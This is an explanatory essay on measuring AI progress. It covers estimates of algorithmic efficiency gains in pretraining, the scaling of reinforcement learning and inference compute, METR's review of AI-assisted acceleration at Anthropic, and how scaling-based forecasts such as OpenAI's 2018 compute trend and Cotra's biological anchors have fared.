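Training compute can be counted, at least by the developer, but the efficiency gain has to come from a comparison with older methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated it from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using their losses on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They started from the Chinchilla equation and added the publication date:

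loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is the base year. The constants a and b determine how fast the loss falls over time for a fixed number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). The team left out the irreducible loss because they could not estimate it precisely from their data.

The researchers then calculated how many extra parameters and tokens would have lowered the loss as much as a year of improvements in methods did. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months (1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8).

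Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version of their paper gave a much wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. The data end in 2023, before the first reasoning models.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their annual rate of efficiency improvement to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in that time, so effective compute would have grown 22-billion-fold. They point out, however, that they did not observe an efficiency gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They also attributed most of the improvement in performance, 60% to 95%, to scaling rather than to better algorithms.

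The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Anson Ho, who led the study, has since written for Epoch AI that a critique of this assumption by Parker Whitfill is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", because the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Better methods and larger budgets also tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate in the data. The team told MIT CSAIL that their approach doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

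### Removing innovations one by one

Experiments avoid some of these problems. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern transformer and reverted one component at a time to an older version. They did this for the activation function, the encoding of word order, the normalization, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer versions had each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

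They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. All the changes together produced a 7.9-fold saving, less than the 21.7-fold saving obtained by multiplying the individual savings. Adding outside estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets and better tokenizers raised the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The optimizer and the other changes made to transformers since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

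The relative compute saving from a new method grows with scale when the method has a steeper scaling law than the old one. Suppose the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.06 for an old design and −0.09 for a new one, and that the two perform equally well at some small scale. If the old design then gets 1,000 times as much compute, the new design can match it with only 100 times as much, because 1,000^(0.06/0.09) = 100, so the saving is tenfold. If the old design gets a million times as much compute, the saving is a hundredfold.

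Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers, with Kaplan's split between parameters and tokens | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

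The first two rows account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain per year from 2012 to 2023. At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations might give a total gain of only about 20-fold.

The 352-fold figure is the weakest part of this. Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, the first two rows still accounted for most of the gain, but the multipliers are sensitive to the slopes. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

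If the result holds, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was a few inventions that became more valuable as training compute grew. The annual rate of progress would then also depend on the method used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year but never changes the method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the developer's efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of dense transformers.

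Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress considerably. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that scale dependence is moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress would be ineffective without limits on compute. Scale dependence is also a reason to doubt that automated AI researchers could speed up progress indefinitely without more chips. Ho considers this kind of runaway progress less likely than before but does not rule it out, partly because better data might overcome the compute bottleneck.

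### How much comes from better data

Ho and colleagues' equation doesn't separate the effects of better algorithms and better text, because both let a model reach the same loss with fewer tokens. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public dataset, starting with GPT-2 and its Reddit-linked web pages and ending with the open model OLMo-2 and the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each model. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text.

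At 10^19 FLOP, better datasets were worth 12 times the compute and better recipes 3.7 times. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the gains did not multiply. Together they were worth about 15 times the compute over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44 times that multiplying them would give.

The choice of benchmarks influenced this result. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, code and patents, did worse than the older set of web pages linked from Reddit, probably because the benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have ranked the datasets differently. The experiment also used only one tokenizer and no machine-written training text.

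Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. A developer who filtered heavily would also have to repeat the remaining text many times. They add that research on model design may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable, which a compute multiplier measured on small models can't measure. So the claim that progress is "mostly data" is well supported for small models answering easy questions, but it is still a guess for the largest models.

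Some evidence comes from larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP and claimed a tenfold gain for its new dataset, although most of the older web datasets it tested were within a factor of three of one another. Ho also finds the fastest estimates hard to explain through algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not that different.

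### Do distillation and post-training count?

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. This is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if only DistilBERT's own training is counted, but there is no gain if BERT's training is included, because training both models took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone.

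Distillation reduces the compute a company needs to catch up, because the larger model already exists, but it doesn't let the leading company train a better model than before with the same compute. An estimate that includes distilled models is therefore better evidence of how quickly others can follow than of how quickly the best methods are improving.

Post-training is harder to classify. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning should count as efficiency gains because they let a small model match a larger base model without them. That is reasonable for anyone who cares about the finished product. But reasoning models also use more compute per answer, so part of the apparent saving in training compute is just moved to inference. Gundlach and colleagues leave the gains from reasoning models out of their total.

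### Recent estimates

The highest estimates include post-training and cover recent models. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had needed the least compute for their level of capability at the time. The compute required for a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

A commenter on Scher's post objected that this result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. If the first model to reach some level of performance used compute inefficiently, the next model to reach it will look like a breakthrough. Ho gives an extreme example in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated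 over 12 months, a fivefold monthly gain becomes 5^12, or about 244-million-fold a year.

The estimates cover such different things that averaging them would make little sense:

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, mainly network design, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small pretraining runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold (1.49 to 1.65) |
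| Scher, overall guess | Catching up, including post-training | 20-fold (2 to 200) |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

Patel and Han's narrow range reflects only the noise in their own experiment, not the uncertainty about large models.

Effective compute depends on an assumed rate of efficiency improvement, though writers sometimes quote it as a direct measurement. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-6 Astra took about 50 times as much training compute as GPT-4 did three and a half years earlier. If efficiency rose twofold a year, its effective compute was about 570 times GPT-4's, compared with 2,300 times at threefold a year and 160,000 times at tenfold. Anyone who quotes one of these figures should give the assumed rate and the base year with it. Long-range forecasts also depend on an assumed rate, including Ajeya Cotra's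 "biological anchors" forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies could estimate their own efficiency gains much better than outsiders can, since they know how much compute each of their models took. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When other developers' models were included, scores had risen 1.4 times as fast. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

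*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This points to faster gains in methods or data. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that training compute grows fourfold a year. If efficiency used to grow threefold a year, effective compute grew 12-fold. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow 12^1.9, or about 112-fold, a year. With training compute still growing fourfold, efficiency would have to grow about 28-fold. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, efficiency would have to grow only about 8-fold.

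METR's result is therefore compatible with either a moderate or a very large rise in efficiency gains. It also estimates progress on well-specified tasks, which may not carry over to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't use that evidence to narrow the range.

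### Falling cost is a separate trend

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It measures the cost of running a model to answer the questions and does not show how much compute went into training the model.

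In the most quoted example, the cost fell faster than average. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the drop at roughly 725-fold. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

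The cost of an answer depends on the model's size, the length of the answer, the chips, the software that runs the model and the provider's profit margin. A change in any of these can lower the cost without making training more efficient. A developer can even lower the cost by spending more on training, for example by overtraining a small model that is cheaper to run than a larger one.

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives two widely different historical rates. The training efficiency of image-recognition models doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, or 0.75 doublings a year. The inference cost of matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU fell more than 280-fold in about two years, which is equivalent to 4.1 efficiency doublings a year. Lu warns that the two rates are not directly comparable.

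*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 revision of the LessWrong post, lists three well-known estimates of efficiency gains, all about three- or fourfold a year. The first is Ho and colleagues' estimate from training data, the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, and the third is from Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025), which used the prices of running open models and corrected for cheaper hardware. Only the first estimates training compute from data, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. *The Price of Progress* also cites earlier studies in which the price of a given level of performance fell anywhere from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level.

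## Experiments on reinforcement learning and inference compute

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI had spent extra compute on reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining and on longer reasoning each time someone used the model.

### How a model learns from checked answers

The kind of RL behind reasoning models needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. In a simplified version of a common method called GRPO, each problem goes through these steps:

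1. The model writes several answers, for example 16, each with its own reasoning.
2. The program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so correct answers get +0.75 and wrong ones get −0.25. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a base model that sometimes succeeds and many problems that it doesn't always solve.

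Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise benchmark scores a lot without changing the pretraining loss, which is measured on the base model. A base model that solves a problem in 25% of its attempts might solve it in 75% after RL, without learning any new facts.

### The o1 charts and their logarithmic axes

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 and charted its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, against RL compute and, separately, against inference compute. In both charts, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the compute axes had no numbers on them.

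A later version of the charts gave relative amounts of compute. From these, Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, read off that 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. That is 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. If an answer at 20% accuracy cost $1, the line would mean:

| Accuracy | Cost per answer | Extra cost of the last 30 points | Points gained per extra dollar |
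|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 | – | – |
| 50% | $10 | $9 | 3.3 |
| 80% | $100 | $90 | 0.33 |

The two 30-point gains look identical on the chart, but the later one takes ten times as much compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord warns that many people got excited about o1 and o3 because they misread such charts. A logarithmic vertical axis, as in charts of Moore's law, has the opposite effect, because it makes exponential growth look merely steady.

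The line also can't stay straight, because another tenfold increase would take accuracy to 110%. It is probably the middle of an S-curve.

### How far the returns to RL are predictable

The largest public experiment is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. They fitted an S-curve to the share of held-out problems the model solved:

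pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, and C is RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

The ceiling depended on the method. In one comparison, calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model reason for longer slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. A flattening curve therefore shows the limit of one model trained with one method, and a better method or base model may go further.

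It is also hard to tell early on whether a curve will flatten. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to the first 200 steps of two training runs. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When the researchers extended the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code flattened. Both fits predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning.

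Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports straight-line gains on a logarithmic axis for a commercial model, but it measures RL in training steps and doesn't give the FLOP used. None of these results supports a forecast across a thousandfold increase in RL compute.

The choice of metric also matters, as it does for pretraining. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games. Average game scores did not extrapolate well. Elo ratings, calculated from how often one agent outscored another, rose by about 220 to 240 points per tenfold increase in compute. That trend held up to 100 times the compute of the smaller runs. The agents were not language models, so these numbers don't carry over to language model training.

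The results of RL also depend on the pretraining before it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes experiments on small language models that were pretrained on human chess games and then trained with RL on puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and those pretrained on more text gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The best share of compute to use for RL rose with total compute, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed a similar link between pretraining and RL.

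These results support Ivanov's suggestion that a limit on pretraining loss could also reduce the gains from post-training, at least for small models.

### Does RL create new abilities?

Some researchers argue that RL only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. They test this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once.

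Cheng and colleagues found that RL most often raised the success rate for a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024.

The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained model, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to that question. These strategies were not necessarily new, because a strategy that the base model used once in 100 attempts would be missing from 16 answers about 85% of the time.

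In the chess experiments, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred when the puzzles were easy. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

So the claim that RL adds nothing new is too strong, and it often matters little to users whether RL adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. A base model that finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts can't usefully prove the theorem if nobody can tell which attempt is right, whereas a model that succeeds half the time can.

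### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

In November 2025, Ord argued that RL compute gives much worse returns than inference compute and would soon become too expensive to scale. On the o1 chart, 100 times as much RL compute raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. Ord treats this slope as half that of the inference chart, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute but only 100 times as much inference compute.

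Working directly from the accuracy figures gives somewhat lower numbers:

| Chart | Gain per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| o1, inference compute | 30 points | 100 times |
| o1, RL compute | 16.5 points | About 4,300 times |
| o1 and o3, RL compute | 15.5 points | About 7,400 times |

The last row comes from OpenAI's launch chart for o3, which shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord's figure is a fair rounding, and the gap between RL and inference is large either way.

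The early gains were still cheap, because developers had spent so little on RL. Suppose that pretraining costs 1 unit of compute and RL starts at 0.01:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

As long as the line stays straight, each row adds about the same number of points, but the first step increases total training compute by only 9% and the last increases it more than ninefold. A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 its Grok 4 had reached the row where RL compute equals pretraining compute.

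Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* noted earlier that year that OpenAI had used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. It similarly argued that increases like that can't continue once RL takes up much of a developer's total training compute, which was growing only about fourfold a year.

Other developers were further from that point. Khatri and colleagues put the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining. Epoch AI had estimated about 20% for the related model R1, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Doing that much computation in 100,000 GPU-hours would have required each chip to sustain 84% of its 8-bit peak speed, so Epoch's estimate was probably too high unless R1's run was much longer. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%, but it had first learned from another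 model's written reasoning. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how much RL a model has had.

Ord also compares RL with pretraining, where compute increased roughly a hundredfold between GPT generations. Two earlier studies Ord cites suggest that matching the gain from one such increase takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, it would take about 1,000,000 times as much RL compute. For Grok 4, this would mean replacing every GPU in the data center that trained it with five data centers of that size.

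Part of the explanation is that RL provides little information per token. In Khatri and colleagues' runs, a model could generate 12,288 tokens of reasoning before it received any feedback on whether its answer was right, whereas pretraining provides feedback on every token.

Ord also claims that RL helps mostly by making longer reasoning useful. At equal length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did only slightly better than the non-reasoning 3.6 on a version of AIME. Most of its advantage came from reasoning about 30 times as long, which takes more compute for every answer. But the two effects can't be fully separated, since RL enabled the model to make good use of the extra length.

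### Objections to Ord's argument

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL helps largely through longer outputs, but calls the evidence on the returns to RL thin. The slopes come from a few points on one company's charts, and better methods can change the slopes. Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, although they tested it with much less compute than o1 or o3 used.

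If the RL slope for o1 were twice as steep, RL would need only about as large an increase in compute as inference for the same gain, and the million-fold estimate would fall to about a thousandfold. The estimate is too sensitive to the slope to show that RL will never again provide a gain as large as a new GPT generation.

The cost of longer reasoning may also be temporary. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, though its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold. RL can also shorten reasoning. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning during training, and the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further.

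A commenter on the LessWrong post *o1 a technical primer* points out that the two o1 charts probably cover very different absolute amounts of compute. A company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars once on training, but not on each answer, so multiplying a small RL budget by 10,000 can cost less than multiplying the compute for every future answer by 100.

Ord accepts that RL has been worth the compute so far. The strongest part of his argument is the arithmetic of the training budget, which holds whatever the slope. Once RL dominates total training compute, doing ten times as much RL takes almost ten times as much compute overall. The slope is much less certain, and a developer can improve it with better problems, methods or base models.

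### More attempts, longer reasoning or a larger model

A developer can spend inference compute by sampling many answers instead of one long one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt on a third of a benchmark's problems, 1% on another third and 0.1% on the rest. If attempts are independent and a checker recognises any correct answer, these are the expected scores:

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
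|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 88% |

This is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis, although the model never gets any better at reasoning. Ord cites a 2024 paper, *Large Language Monkeys*, in which real experiments had similar results. The straight line on OpenAI's inference chart therefore doesn't show that o1 used its compute better than brute force would, though Ord guesses that it did.

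Without a perfect checker, the developer needs another way to choose among a model's answers. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring model ranked 1,000 attempts, about 16 times as many.

Access to a checker can matter even more. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, the limit for human contestants. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

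Many attempts can run at the same time, so they don't have to make the user wait longer. Meta uses this approach in Muse Spark's Contemplating mode, where several agents reason in parallel.

The alternative is to train a larger model. Ord cites a ratio at which 1,000 times as much inference can replace 100 times as much training. Under Chinchilla's rule, the model with 100 times the training compute would have 10 times the parameters and use 10 times as much compute per token. The smaller model, reasoning 1,000 times as long, would therefore use 100 times as much compute per answer as the larger one.

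The larger model then needs less compute overall if running the smaller model normally, without the extra reasoning, would use more than a tenth of the compute that trained it. For a model like GPT-3, a tenth of the training compute is enough to process 90 billion tokens. Extra inference therefore suits a few very valuable problems, while a popular product may justify training the larger model. The exact break-even point depends on a ratio that may not hold for current models.

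### Scores without a compute budget

OpenAI's results for o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles show how misleading a score can be on its own. o1 scored 32%, and a few months later o3 scored 88%. But according to Ord, the high-compute version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark.

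Nobody outside OpenAI could tell from this how much better o3 was at equal cost. Ord expected costs to fall about fourfold a year, a rate that would close a thousandfold gap in five years. At the 13-fold annual fall that Roodman later estimated for other benchmarks, the gap would close in less than three years.

Models can differ as much in running time as in cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports that o1 took 70 hours on 400 public puzzles, while GPT-4o took 30 minutes. Epoch AI labels many entries in its capability index with a reasoning setting, such as "high" or "64k thinking", which identifies the version it tested. For a fair comparison, a reader also needs the cost or number of tokens per question, the number of attempts, how the developer chose the final answer, and which tools the model could use. A curve of accuracy against cost is even better, because one model may lead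 on a small budget and another on a large one.

### What pretraining compute leaves out

Developers can improve a model substantially without a larger pretraining run, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta as saying that it "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for the update. Someone who tracked only pretraining could miss such an improvement, and many of the 2024 claims that scaling had stopped were only about pretraining.

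Pretraining compute can also understate how much compute a model uses. If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and another 10^25 for RL, the pretraining figure covers half of the training compute. If the model then reasons 30 times as long as its predecessor, each answer takes about 30 times as much compute, which no training figure includes. A forecaster who leaves out both RL and inference compute will overestimate how much pretraining improved the model.

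Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of its four measures. Those three focus on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, so progress may have been slower in work that is harder to grade.

Developers also have to find or make suitable tasks, and a FLOP count doesn't measure that work. SemiAnalysis' *The future of Meta superintelligence* reports that three suppliers of training data and RL tasks each have over $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. A developer with plenty of chips can still run short of problems that are hard enough to teach the model something and clear enough for a program to grade.

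## How forecasts based on scaling have fared

Forecasters who rely on scaling first project how much compute will be available to developers, then judge what a model trained with that much compute will be able to do. Many have got one of these right and the other wrong.

### The 2018 compute trend

The best-known early projection is OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 analysis usually called "AI and Compute". OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems by counting operations where it could, and otherwise from the number of chips, the training time and an assumed utilisation of about 33%. Training compute had grown 300,000-fold, or roughly tenfold a year, from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system of 2017.

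The forecast was cautious. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, and saw reasons why it could last several more years. To connect compute to capability, OpenAI offered one general observation, that within many current domains more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance".

Other people concluded that the trend must soon end. By OpenAI's figures, the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and the whole world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Starting from $5 million, tenfold annual growth would pass $1 trillion in a little over five years if chips got no cheaper. Carey (2018) estimated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the trend could continue for at most 3.5 to 10 years. The forum post *On AI and Compute* summarises a more pessimistic argument by Ben Garfinkel. Garfinkel reasoned that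 if recent progress had required such huge increases in compute, people should lower their estimate of how far additional compute would advance the field. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the growth couldn't last long and might already be slowing, partly because of the cost of training and the limited supply of AI chips.

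They were right about compute, and growth slowed earlier than the range Carey gave. According to CSET, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model. That is only twice AlphaGo Zero's multiple, although the trend implied a rise of several hundredfold over the more than two years in between. If the *New York Times* estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, compute grew by an average of about 2.7-fold a year from AlphaGo Zero to Astra.

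But AI progress did not slow down with the trend. GPT-3, GPT-4 and the boom in language models came after the trend broke. OpenAI's chart did not measure ability, so nobody could tell from it how much progress a given amount of compute would bring.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report asked when a developer would be able to afford the compute for a "transformative" model. Copies of such a model would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, Cotra's method has four steps:

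1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train the model with 2020 methods. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and made six guesses about how much compute it took to "train" a brain or would take to train a network like one. These are the anchors.
2. Give each anchor a weight and combine them into one probability distribution.
3. Project how much compute a developer could afford each year, adjusted for better methods.
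4. For each year, calculate the probability that the affordable amount covers the required amount.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
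| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The horizon is how long a person would take to process the data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a research project might wait months for it. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty. In the table, a thousandfold longer horizon raises the compute about 300-fold. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

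For the third step, Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and training efficiency would double every two to three years. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year.

Cotra estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and gave 2050 as a rounded median.

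That date is still far off, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but its inputs can be checked. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post-mortem on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that Cotra got most of the hard parts right, including the central role of compute. He blames one input, the growth in training efficiency. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later put it at about 200%, which means efficiency tripled each year.

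Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study of six image-recognition models, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't optimise directly for a model nobody has trained the way they can for a narrow benchmark. Alexander replies that matching AlexNet had become easy, and that methods have improved much faster on hard tasks. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this estimate than on the forecast's other inputs.

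The effect is easy to see with a single anchor. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, so the medium-horizon anchor was 11 orders of magnitude away. If growth had been constant from 2020, a developer could have afforded that much effective compute in these years:

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates for the period after 2025 | 2.5-fold | 2048 |
| The same, but with efficiency growing threefold | 5.6-fold | 2035 |
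| Physical compute also growing 3.6-fold, as Epoch AI estimates | 10.8-fold | 2031 |

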